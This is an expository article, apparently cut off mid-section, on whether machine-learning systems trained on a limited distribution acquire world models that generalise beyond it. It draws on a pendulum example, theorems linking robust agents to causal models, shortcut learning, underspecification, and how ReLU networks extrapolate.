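# Does a system trained on a finite distribution acquire a model of the unseen domain it must later handle?

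## Training data, the domain and the part left out

In machine learning, people get a computer program to do a task by fitting it to examples instead of writing out the rules. The examples are finite, and they nearly always cover only some of the situations in which people later use the program. Engineers may fit a traffic-signal controller to one season's traffic and run it in the next, or fit a weather model to past decades and use it in a warmer one. Some of these systems keep working in conditions their examples did not include, and some fail badly. Researchers disagree about what either outcome shows. Success might mean that the system has learned how its subject works, so that the new case follows from the old ones. It might also mean that the new case was less new than it looked, or that the builders put the missing knowledge in themselves.

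The *domain* is the whole set of cases a system may have to handle, together with the regularities that govern them. The *training distribution* gives the probability of drawing each case as a training example, and the *training cut* is the part of the domain those examples can come from. Only the rest of the domain counts as unseen here. A photograph missing from the training set is still inside the cut if the same camera on the same street could have produced it.

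### What training does and what a test guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who must learn to tell from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The newcomer tastes a number of papayas and notes the colour, softness and taste of each. A probability distribution D governs which papayas turn up, and a labelling function f gives the correct verdict on each. The newcomer knows neither and has to produce a prediction rule h. What matters is the *true error*, the probability that h is wrong about a papaya x that D supplies:

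L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The newcomer cannot compute this, so he or she usually computes the *training error*, the share of the tasted papayas that h misclassifies, and chooses the rule that makes it smallest. Training a neural network applies the same principle on a larger scale. An algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters, a little at a time, to reduce the average error on the examples.

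Low training error proves little by itself. A rule that memorises every papaya tasted and labels all others "not tasty" makes no mistakes on the sample. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example, where half of all papayas are tasty, it is wrong half the time on new ones. This is *overfitting*. To prevent it, they restrict the available rules before seeing any data, for instance to rules that mark off a rectangle of colours and softnesses as tasty. Such a restriction is an *inductive bias*, which more generally means a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. In a neural network, the bias comes from the architecture and the training algorithm more than from an explicit list of permitted rules. Every learner has an inductive bias, and Ben David (2024) tells students that there is no learning without prior knowledge.

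To find out whether a rule has overfitted, practitioners set some examples aside before training and measure the error on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says machine learning depends on this one simple trick. It works for the same reason that an opinion poll works. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the average error on the held-out examples estimates the true error when the examples had no part in building the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives the number needed. With 10,000 held-out cases, the chance that the measured error rate misses the true one by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand.

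The bound holds for any model, however it produces its answers. A lookup table and a botanist's theory of ripening have the same guarantee if they get the same score, which is one reason the score alone is weak evidence about what a system has learned.

The guarantee also doesn't cover cases that D never produces, because the true error is an average weighted by D, and those cases have weight zero. Suppose that the island's growers never bring green, mushy papayas to market. Two rules that agree on every papaya in the market but disagree on every green, mushy one have the same true error, and a larger test set will not separate them. Chen and Xia (2026) make the general point in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that outside the region a distribution covers, the relation it defines between input and output is arbitrary, so nobody can estimate it from samples. The same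 holds for language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that two language models can reach the same lowest possible test error and still behave differently on openings that the training distribution never produces.

Very rare cases pose nearly the same problem as cases left out entirely. If a kind of case makes up one in 100,000 of the distribution, getting every such case wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to a model's true error, far too little for an ordinary test to detect.

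Any conclusion beyond expected error on the same problem therefore needs further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state and defend. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, reports that researchers have often found that good scores on same-distribution tests do not indicate good performance on the harder kinds of generalisation that users want.

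### How new cases can differ from old ones

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of cases in training and the distribution in use. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* is good performance despite such a shift, especially on cases outside the part of the domain that training covered. The term covers situations that have little in common.

Sometimes only the frequencies of familiar cases change between training and use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as a mixture of the same sub-populations with new weights. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives a common example, in which a few categories supply most of the training data but all categories are about equally common in the test data. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of common cases and 30% of rare ones. If common cases make up 95% of the training distribution,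 its overall error on that distribution is 3.4%. If the two kinds are equally frequent in use, the same model's error is 16%. The second figure could have been calculated in advance from the separate error rates, because the held-out data already contained both kinds of case.

A change in the relation between input and output is more serious, because the old examples then become misleading. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a signal controller that receives the number of vehicles in each lane. When the pattern of traffic changes, the same counts can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes. Statisticians call this *concept shift*, and use *covariate shift* for cases where the inputs change but the relation does not. Which term applies depends partly on what is recorded. The lane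 counts leave out vehicles on their way from the next junction. If the controller received those as well, the relation might turn out to be unchanged, with only the inputs unfamiliar.

If the relation stays the same, prediction depends on where the new cases lie relative to the training data. Predicting for cases in a gap inside the seen range, with training cases all around them, is *interpolation*, while predicting for cases beyond that range, such as traffic heavier than any in the training data, is *extrapolation*. The same-distribution guarantee covers neither, because both regions have probability zero under the training distribution. Interpolation feels safer because people assume, usually with good reason, that the relation doesn't change abruptly between training cases.

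When a system takes several inputs, it can have seen each one in training but never that combination. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a test of such cases for programs that generate video. Each scene combines four of eight object types, giving 70 possible groupings, of which they used at most 60 for training and held back ten. Success on the unseen groupings is called *combinatorial generalisation*, and they place it between the same-distribution test and prediction outside the trained range.

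### A pendulum with the large swings left out

A pendulum illustrates the difficulty with only one input, the release angle. The domain is the swings of a weight on a light rigid rod 1.5 metres long, released from any angle up to 90 degrees from the vertical. The task is to predict the period, the time of one full swing there and back. All the training examples come from the training cut, releases at 10 degrees or less.

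The school formula for the period is T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For this pendulum it gives 2.457 seconds, whatever the angle of release. The formula is an approximation, and a derivation published by Trinity College, Cambridge gives a period longer by a factor of about 1 + A²/16, where A is the angle of release in radians. At 10 degrees the excess is 0.19%, less than five thousandths of a second. Kidd and Fogg's *A Simple Formula for the Large-Angle Pendulum Period* gives an excess of about 18% at 90 degrees, or more than four tenths of a second for this pendulum.

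Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, put the error of a person with a stopwatch at about 0.2 seconds, some forty times the amount by which a 10-degree swing lengthens the period. Timing ten consecutive swings cuts the error per swing to about 0.02 seconds, still four times that amount. On a modest number of such timings, a constant period fits as well as the true law. A learner whose inductive bias favours simple functions will choose the constant period because it is simpler. This rule will pass a held-out test on small swings but will be badly wrong at 90 degrees.

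Lima and Arun timed their pendulum electronically, to within milliseconds. With enough readings this precise, an analyst would notice the period gradually increasing, but might not be able to tell which rule it follows, because many rising curves begin in the same way. The table gives this pendulum's period under four rules, taking g as 9.81 m/s².

| Rule for the period | Release at 10° | Release at 90° |
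|---|---|---|
| Constant, T₀ | 2.457 s | 2.457 s |
| Bernoulli's formula of 1749, T₀(1 + A²/16) | 2.462 s | 2.836 s |
| Exact period of an ideal pendulum | 2.462 s | 2.900 s |
| Kidd and Fogg's approximation, T₀/√cos(A/2) | 2.462 s | 2.922 s |

The three rising rules differ by at most about a hundred-thousandth of a second at 10 degrees, but by nearly a tenth of a second at 90 degrees.

Now give the analyst one further fact: the force that pulls the weight back varies with the sine of its angle from the vertical. No measurement of a large swing comes with it. The equation of motion is then

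d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle at time t, and the only unknown is the ratio g/L. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the equation becomes that of a simple oscillator with period T₀. The small swings therefore fix the ratio, at (2π/T₀)². From there the analyst can use the conservation of energy to find the weight's speed at every angle, add up the time it spends on each stretch of the arc, and so obtain the period for any release:

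T = T₀ × (2/π) × K(sin(A/2)).

K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, whose values can be looked up in tables. For a release at 90 degrees, K is 1.854, so T is 1.180 × T₀, or 2.900 seconds. A 1% error in the estimate of T₀ produces a 1% error in T. With this formula, stopwatch timings too coarse to distinguish a constant period from a rising one are good enough to predict the period far outside the cut.

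In this example the sine rule is a *supplied relation*, a statement about how quantities in the domain depend on one another that the learner gets from a source other than its training samples. With the ratio g/L filled in, it is also a small *world model*, a representation of a domain's states and how they change that can be used to make predictions for many tasks. Kang and colleagues use the same two ingredients for video: hidden quantities such as position and velocity, and a law that determines their future values from their present ones. The pendulum's state is its angle and the rate at which the angle changes. Someone who has the law can work out the period and, just as readily, the speed at the lowest point or the time the weight takes to fall from 40 degrees to 20, neither of which the constant-period rule can give.

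The supplied relation also holds only over a limited range, though. Kidd and Fogg started with a ball on a light thread but had to switch to a heavy metal bar, partly because the thread stretched. Lima and Arun find a systematic error in timings of swings above 35 degrees, which they attribute to air resistance. The sine rule alone describes an ideal pendulum, and we cannot tell from small swings whether a real one stays close enough to the ideal at 90 degrees.

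The question is whether a system trained only on the small swings ever acquires something like the sine rule and, if it does, whether the rule came from the swings or from something else.

### Four views

One view is that handling new conditions well requires a model of the world, so a system that keeps succeeding as conditions change must have acquired one. Sceptics hold that training produces rules that work only near the training data, however well they do on a held-out test. Others argue on logical grounds that no learner, human or machine, can infer what lies outside the part of the domain its data covers unless it also draws on relations from elsewhere. Some researchers think that most apparent generalisation by present systems reflects training data so broad that few test cases are really new.

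Some of these views are compatible. A system could have a genuine world model because of its inductive bias, which would fit the views of both the first camp and the logicians.

Researchers disagree about what counts as having a model. Some accept correct answers across enough different tasks, while others want evidence that the system internally represents the pendulum's angle and speed, or their equivalents, and uses them. They also disagree about whether a fitted rule would stay accurate in the part of the domain left out of training, become gradually less accurate, or fail as soon as it left the range of the training data. A third disagreement is whether the learner must be given something as exact as the sine rule or only a much weaker hint, and whether a broad enough collection of examples could replace either.

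## The view that handling new conditions requires a model of the world

The idea that good control requires a model is older than machine learning. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system's behaviour within bounds, as a thermostat does for a room. The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that Conant and Ashby showed only that at least one of the best possible regulators responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A regulator that responds identically to every state meets this condition, and it would be odd to call that a model of the system.

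The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues grant that later work has largely supported him, since engineers have built agents that handle many tasks and environments without an explicit model. But they argue that a sufficiently capable agent must have acquired a model anyway. Their proof and an earlier one by Richens and Everitt are the strongest support for the view that a model is necessary, because neither depends on the agent's design or on how it was trained.

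### Coping with every change of conditions

Richens and Everitt represent a domain as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences and never form a loop. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its direct causes. For a hospital ward, one table might give the chance of fever with and without a certain infection. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete state of the ward.

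An analyst can also use the network to predict the effects of an *intervention*, an outside change to one part of a system that leaves its other mechanisms as they were, by replacing the table for the altered variable and keeping the rest. The theorems use *local* interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Fixing every patient's temperature at 37 degrees and raising every temperature by one degree are both local interventions. An examiner can describe such a change to an agent without revealing the direction of the arrows, which matters because the aim is to show that the agent already has this information. A *mixture* applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

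The agent receives some information about a case and makes a single decision, and a utility function scores the result. The agent's *regret* is the best possible average score minus its own average score. It satisfies a regret bound δ if its regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the new conditions. Adapting to an unannounced change is harder, so it requires at least the knowledge needed to adapt to an announced one.

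The argument also requires that the decision not influence the variables that determine its payoff, which is true of a diagnosis or a forecast but not of driving a car. Finally, it requires that no single policy be best under all conditions, because an agent with such a policy would not need to learn about its surroundings.

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems under these conditions. The first is that anyone who has the agent's optimal policies for all the mixtures can work out the whole causal network for the variables that influence utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. This holds for "almost all" tasks, meaning that the exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For instance, a variable that affects only the spread of the outcomes and never their average does not affect the decisions of an agent that maximises the average.

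The second theorem shows that the policies of agents with some regret determine an approximate network. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The reconstruction may miss some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones. The third theorem shows the converse, that someone who has the causal network can find the best policy for any intervention and any utility function over its variables, and that an approximate network gives policies with small regret. Together, the theorems show that a causal model is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

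Richens and Everitt illustrate the claim with a doctor who assesses patients' risk from their signs and medical history. The hospital moves the doctor to a ward where everyone has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment by making random decisions. To keep making good decisions on this ward and every other ward that differs in a similar way, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms affect one another. By the second theorem, a medical AI system with the same ability needs an equally accurate causal model.

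### Reading the network off the decisions

The proof is a procedure for extracting the network by asking the agent questions. A small example from Richens and Everitt shows how it works, with numbers added here for illustration. Patients may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can remove them. A doctor decides whether to give everyone on the ward a pain-relief drug, whose benefit depends on which diseases a patient has.

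Suppose that, among patients without X, the drug is worth +1 to a patient with Y and −1 to a patient without Y. A doctor who maximizes average benefit will give the drug if more than half the patients have Y. An examiner who knows these values wants to find out how common Y would be if a treatment removed X from everybody. The examiner describes a ward where every patient has had this treatment, and the doctor withholds the drug. The examiner can conclude that at most half the patients would have Y.

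To get an exact figure, the examiner describes mixed wards. In a proportion q of the patients, the treatment has removed X and done nothing else. In the rest, X is absent and Y is certainly present. The examiner lowers q from 1 and finds that the doctor's decision flips at q = 0.625. At that point the two options are equally good, so exactly half the patients on the ward have Y. If p is the share with Y among those who merely lost X,

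0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.2. The examiner now knows that Y would affect 20% of patients if X were absent, a number the doctor never stated.

The examiner then repeats the exercise for a ward where everyone has X. If the share with Y differs, X influences Y; if not, the examiner swaps X and Y and tests whether Y influences X. In a larger network, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works back through their causes one at a time. The agent makes only one kind of decision throughout, but the examiner can use those decisions to work out how variables the agent may never observe affect one another.

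Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated domains with two hidden variables and one yes-or-no decision. The procedure found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the domains, even when the agents' regret could reach 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions. A random guess between the two possible causal directions would be right about half the time. Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision rather than training the agents, and let the agent choose at random whenever the other decision stayed within the regret bound. The simulations therefore show that the procedure tolerates imperfect agents, but they don't test whether training would produce such agents.

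### New goals in a familiar environment

Richens and colleagues turned from new conditions to new goals. The environment stays the same, and the agent can always see the environment's complete state. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

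A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has *depth* n. Goals can also offer a choice. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent with *failure rate* δ must have, for every goal up to depth n, a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed with probability 0.6 or more.

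An agent's choices between two ways of meeting a goal reveal the transition probabilities. For example, a robot can push a stiff door, which opens on an unknown fraction P of pushes. An examiner gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first, and then the door must open on at most k of the next 25 pushes, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open on more than k of them. The robot cannot affect how often the door opens, so its best plan is to bet on the likelier outcome, and its first turn shows which outcome it chose.

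If the true value of P is 0.3, the chance of at most 6 openings in 25 pushes is about 34%, so a perfect agent turns right when k = 6. The chance of at most 7 is about 51%, so it turns left when k = 7. The examiner, who sees only the turns, notes the switch at 7 and estimates P as 7/25, or 0.28. Goals with more pushes allow a more precise estimate. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the door and one for the outcome, and the first turn adds another, so a goal with 25 pushes has a depth of 51.

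For any agent that meets the standard, Richens and colleagues prove that

error in the estimate of P ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. Cutting the error by a factor of ten requires about a hundred times the depth. Long goals can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent with δ = 0.9 achieves at least a tenth of the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 5,001, its choices still determine a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.03.

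The bound is much less demanding for rare events. If P is 0.01, the permitted error at depth 51 is about 0.02 even for a perfect agent, so an estimate of zero would pass. An agent can therefore meet this requirement without having learned that the event is possible, even though the requirement is stronger than a good held-out test score, which rare cases barely affect.

Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on agents that had learned from data. They generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, and gave each agent a record of between 500 and 10,000 randomly chosen steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with 500 steps and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the extraction still worked well on average.

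Deeper questioning helped little when the agents had learned from only 500 steps, and the error was still 0.155 at depth 600. With 20 states and five actions, 500 steps give an average of five trials for each of the 100 combinations, and the examiner cannot extract more accurate information than the agent has. The experiment showed that an outsider could recover an agent's model from its choices alone. It is weaker evidence that models arise unprompted, because Richens and colleagues built these agents to estimate a model from the data and plan with it.

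An agent concerned only with the next step needs no model of the world. To choose perfectly, it has to know which action is most likely to lead to the states it wants, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices are compatible with any single transition probability having any value from 0 to 1, because if all the actions had identical effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that single decisions do reveal a model when the agent makes them well under a huge variety of changed conditions.

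*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since loosened two of the restrictions. The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, which leaves open whether an agent could avoid learning its environment by choosing at random. Cifuentes proves that it cannot if δ is below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin between two exclusive options achieves at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing about which option is more likely to succeed.

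Randomness makes the estimate less precise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and depth 51, Cifuentes's error bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent only at choices between two specific sequences of steps, a much smaller class than all goals of a given depth. The paper extends the theorem to some partially observed environments.

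### How much the theorems establish

In all these results, having a model means that someone could calculate the domain's probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt call such a policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Whether the agent internally represents the domain and uses that representation is a separate question. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it.

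The pendulum illustrates the difference. Suppose a program correctly predicts the period for every release angle up to 90 degrees, with angles and periods rounded so that there are finitely many of each. The causal network for this small domain has one arrow, from angle to period, and a table of periods. The program's answers reproduce that table, so it contains a model in the required sense, even if it only looks up the answers. But the table yields none of the other predictions that follow from the sine rule. The theorem guarantees more than the table only if the domain includes more variables and the program makes good decisions when something changes those variables too.

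Defenders of the view have two good replies. The first is that the information is genuine. The procedure that Richens and colleagues use recovers the environment's true probabilities, which an agent could not have encoded without getting the facts from somewhere. Older theorems, going back to the statistician Leonard Savage, show only that anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if guided by certain beliefs and desires. Those beliefs can be false, and Richens and colleagues note that a theorist could assign some to an agent that acts entirely at random.

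The second reply is that a lookup table soon becomes impractical. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, as Cifuentes points out, so no agent could store a separate answer for each. A real agent that handled this range of goals would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a stored model combined with planning is an obvious candidate. It is reasonable to infer that such an agent would probably work this way, but the proofs don't show it.

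A more serious difficulty is that the theorems require very broad competence. In the 2024 result, the agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including variables it never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still encode part of the network, but they do not prove this. A traffic-signal controller that works in next season's traffic has handled one change. To apply the theorem, engineers would need to know how the controller behaves under all the others, and they could extract the model directly from a record of that behaviour. The theorem therefore does little to help them interpret success under a handful of new conditions, which is usually all the evidence they have.

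The theorem also does not cover some changes, such as Richens and Everitt's examples of new variables entering the domain and a biased selection of the cases that reach the agent. The 2025 theorem covers only new goals in an unchanged environment. In the accompanying experiment, the agents' random steps could take them anywhere in the environment, so no part of it was deliberately withheld from training. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. The transition probabilities are enough for planning, but they generally do not show which of two simultaneous variables influences the other, and this matters when an intervention changes one of them.

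The theorems show that an agent competent under new conditions must have a model of the world. They do not show that any finite course of training produces that competence, and Richens and Everitt state that sometimes none can. If the training data do not determine the causal model, an agent cannot learn the model from them, and so cannot have the robustness that requires it.

In a hypothetical ward, half the patients have an infection, half have an inflammation, and 90% have both or neither. A system learns these frequencies perfectly. A new drug then clears the inflammation from everyone, and the system has to estimate how many patients still have the infection. If the infection causes the inflammation, the answer is half. If the inflammation causes the infection, the answer is 10%, the rate among patients without inflammation. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well, and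 more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem that is part of adapting to new conditions. Extra assumptions about how the data arise, or some observations from a changed ward, even without diagnoses, may solve it. If a change that directly affects only the infection also alters how common the inflammation is, the infection must be the cause. Either way, the samples from the original ward are not enough. Richens and Everitt, who make the strongest argument for world models, therefore agree with those who say that data cannot determine what happens outside the conditions they came from.

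### Whether training can produce the model

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, start from how a network is trained rather than from what it can do. They assume that hidden variables generate everything the network observes, as the positions of objects in a scene determine the pixels of a picture. They also assume that different settings of the hidden variables produce different observations, so a learner could in principle infer the variables from what it observes. By their definition, a network has learned the world model if its internal representation matches the hidden variables, apart from a simple transformation.

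Fitting the data does not guarantee that a learner finds the true hidden variables. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that it can scramble them into others that fit the observations equally well. Their solution is an inductive bias toward simple functions. They treat every variable as either +1 or −1, because computers store all data as bits. Any function of such variables can be written as a sum of products, and its *degree* is the number of variables in the largest product. The function x₁ + x₂ has degree 1, and x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3.

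A network can solve a task directly from the observations, or it can first compute a representation and then solve the task from it. Zhang and colleagues measure the complexity of the two-stage solution as the sum of the degrees of its stages, and assume that training finds the simplest solution. They prove that, for a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than the two-stage one, so a bias toward simple solutions does not favor forming a representation of the hidden variables.

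With many tasks, the network computes the representation once and shares it among them. If there are d hidden variables, the shared stage has d outputs, each of degree at most d, so its total degree is at most d². The two-stage solution has a lower total degree once the reduction summed over all tasks exceeds that amount. With ten hidden variables and a reduction of three degrees per task, 34 tasks are enough, since 34 × 3 = 102, which exceeds 10² = 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word of a text amounts to solving a very large number of tasks at once, which would help to explain why language models form general-purpose representations.

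A simpler representation could still be the wrong one, so their main result, which identifies the hidden variables, also requires tasks that tend to have low degree. They prove that training a network biased toward low-degree solutions on many such tasks recovers the hidden variables, even if some of the tasks are complicated functions of them. The competence theorems leave out this step from a way of training to a model.

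The assumptions are strong. One is that the network finds the solution with the lowest total degree, which real networks do not reliably do, although earlier studies found that several kinds of network tend towards low-degree functions when their inputs are binary. Zhang and colleagues also assume for most of their analysis that every combination of values of the hidden variables has some chance of appearing in training. In the pendulum example, training would have to include some large swings, so the result does not show that a learner could recover the domain's hidden variables from training data that leave out part of the domain. They do prove, in a separate setting, that having the world model helps with out-of-distribution cases.

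The result also depends on the network's architecture, which affects which functions count as simple for it. Zhang and colleagues tested networks on continuing a polynomial beyond the range of the training data and on learning physical laws. Networks they had designed in line with their analysis did better than standard ones on both tasks. Some of what these networks needed to succeed therefore came from their designers.

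## The view that training produces rules that hold only near the data

Different rules can fit the training examples equally well, so the examples alone do not determine which one a network learns. Sceptics think the learned rule usually depends on peculiarities of the training data and fails when those change. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to cope with every change must have a model of the world. Sceptics can accept this result but doubt that ordinary training produces such an agent.

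### Rules that fit for the wrong reason

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test cases from the training distribution but fails on cases from a different one, where the intended rule would still work. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital was enough to predict it fairly well.

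Geirhos and colleagues also built a case simple enough to show all the candidate rules. They made 4,000 images, each with a star or a moon on an empty canvas. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the other two. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The researchers first trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. It classified all the training images correctly. When they placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance level, so it had been relying on position.

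A convolutional network scored 100% on both sets of images. Such a network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, and this one then averaged the results, which discards most of the information about position. The training images were the same, so the architecture made the difference. The convolutional network may not have used shape, though. A rule that counted white pixels would have scored just as well, because the new test changed the shapes' positions but not their sizes.

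Geirhos and colleagues stress that a network that has learned a shortcut does generalise, but in a way nobody intended. The position rule gives an answer for every new image. They also argue that larger datasets do not remove the problem, because the misleading regularities often occur naturally. Most photographs of cows show grass, however many photographs are collected. Four years later, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) still called shortcut learning ubiquitous among the failures of neural networks in *Be Persistent*, and sought a unified way to detect it.

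### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two networks with the same training often have different defects, so shortcuts don't come only from the data. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution.

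To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated versions.

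Scale helped with part of the problem. D'Amour and colleagues gave the same tests to copies of a larger network that had first trained on another collection of about 300 million images. On pixelated photographs, the copies averaged 55.5% accuracy and varied by 0.8 points, less than copies of the smaller network. On photographs with reduced contrast, they varied by 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network. In a medical example, ten networks graded photographs of the retina and differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. They performed similarly on images from the cameras used in training but differed on images from a new type of camera.

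The problem can arise even when the learner has the right equations. In a standard model of epidemics, the number of infected people early on grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how readily the disease spreads and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.1 per day, for example, fits both D = 5 days with β = 0.3 and D = 20 days with β = 0.15. In the model, about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues showed in a simulation that the forecast then depends on the fitting procedure's starting value for D. The pendulum was easier because the sine rule left only one unknown, and small swings were enough to determine it.

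### What a standard network does outside the data

These experiments show that a network's behaviour outside the training distribution can be arbitrary, but for some networks its form is predictable. Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The graph of one such unit is a line with a single bend. A network with one input adds up many of these, so its graph consists of straight pieces and has no bends beyond the last one.

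A ReLU network's output could still bend in useful ways far beyond the data, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, analysed where training puts the bends. They proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin, and that at distance t the slope differs from its final value by at most an amount proportional to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly straight soon after leaving the training range.

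An idealised example shows how this produces rules that hold near the data. Suppose a network has learned x² exactly for all x between −1 and 1, and continues beyond 1 in a straight line with the slope it had there. At x = 1 the value is 1 and the slope is 2, so the network's prediction further out is

1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1.

Suppose a network trained on samples of y = x² near x = 1 learns the tangent line y = 2x − 1. At x = 3 it predicts 5, but the true value is 9. The error is (x − 1)², which is 0.01 at x = 1.1 and 81 at x = 10. A real network's slope would depend on the details of its training, but nothing in the samples would make its predictions curve upwards in the right way.

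The same calculation applies to the pendulum. A network that had learned the period perfectly for releases up to 10 degrees, and extrapolated in a straight line from the slope there, would predict about 2.54 seconds for a release at 90 degrees. This is closer than the constant rule's 2.46 seconds but still well short of the true 2.90.

Xu and colleagues also showed that if the true function is linear, the idealised network extrapolates it correctly everywhere, given enough training cases in every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training range were much larger when one input never varied in training or took only positive values. The choice of units also affects which functions a network can extrapolate. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

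For more complicated tasks, designers can build the difficult part into the architecture. A program can find the shortest route through a road network by repeatedly updating its distance estimate for each junction. It adds each neighbouring junction's estimate to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. Xu and colleagues trained *graph neural networks*, which pass information between connected points in a similar way, on this task. When the architecture took the minimum, the trained part only had to learn addition, which is linear, and the network gave good answers for road networks with new sizes and road lengths. Answers outside the training range were much worse when the architecture summed the values instead, because the trained part then had to learn to approximate the minimum.

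They did something similar for bodies moving under gravity. Besides masses, positions and velocities, they gave the network, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of their distance. The network's other inputs already contained everything needed to calculate this quantity, but supplying it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances. It helped much less inside the training range. So the networks that extrapolated had been given a relation, either in their design or in their inputs, and an ordinary held-out test would hardly have shown that they needed it.

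### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models are built mainly from *transformers*, more complicated networks that the theorem does not cover. But language models seem to solve some exact problems by combining rough rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete short sums such as "226 − 68 =". They concentrated on Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, and gave it no extra training in arithmetic.

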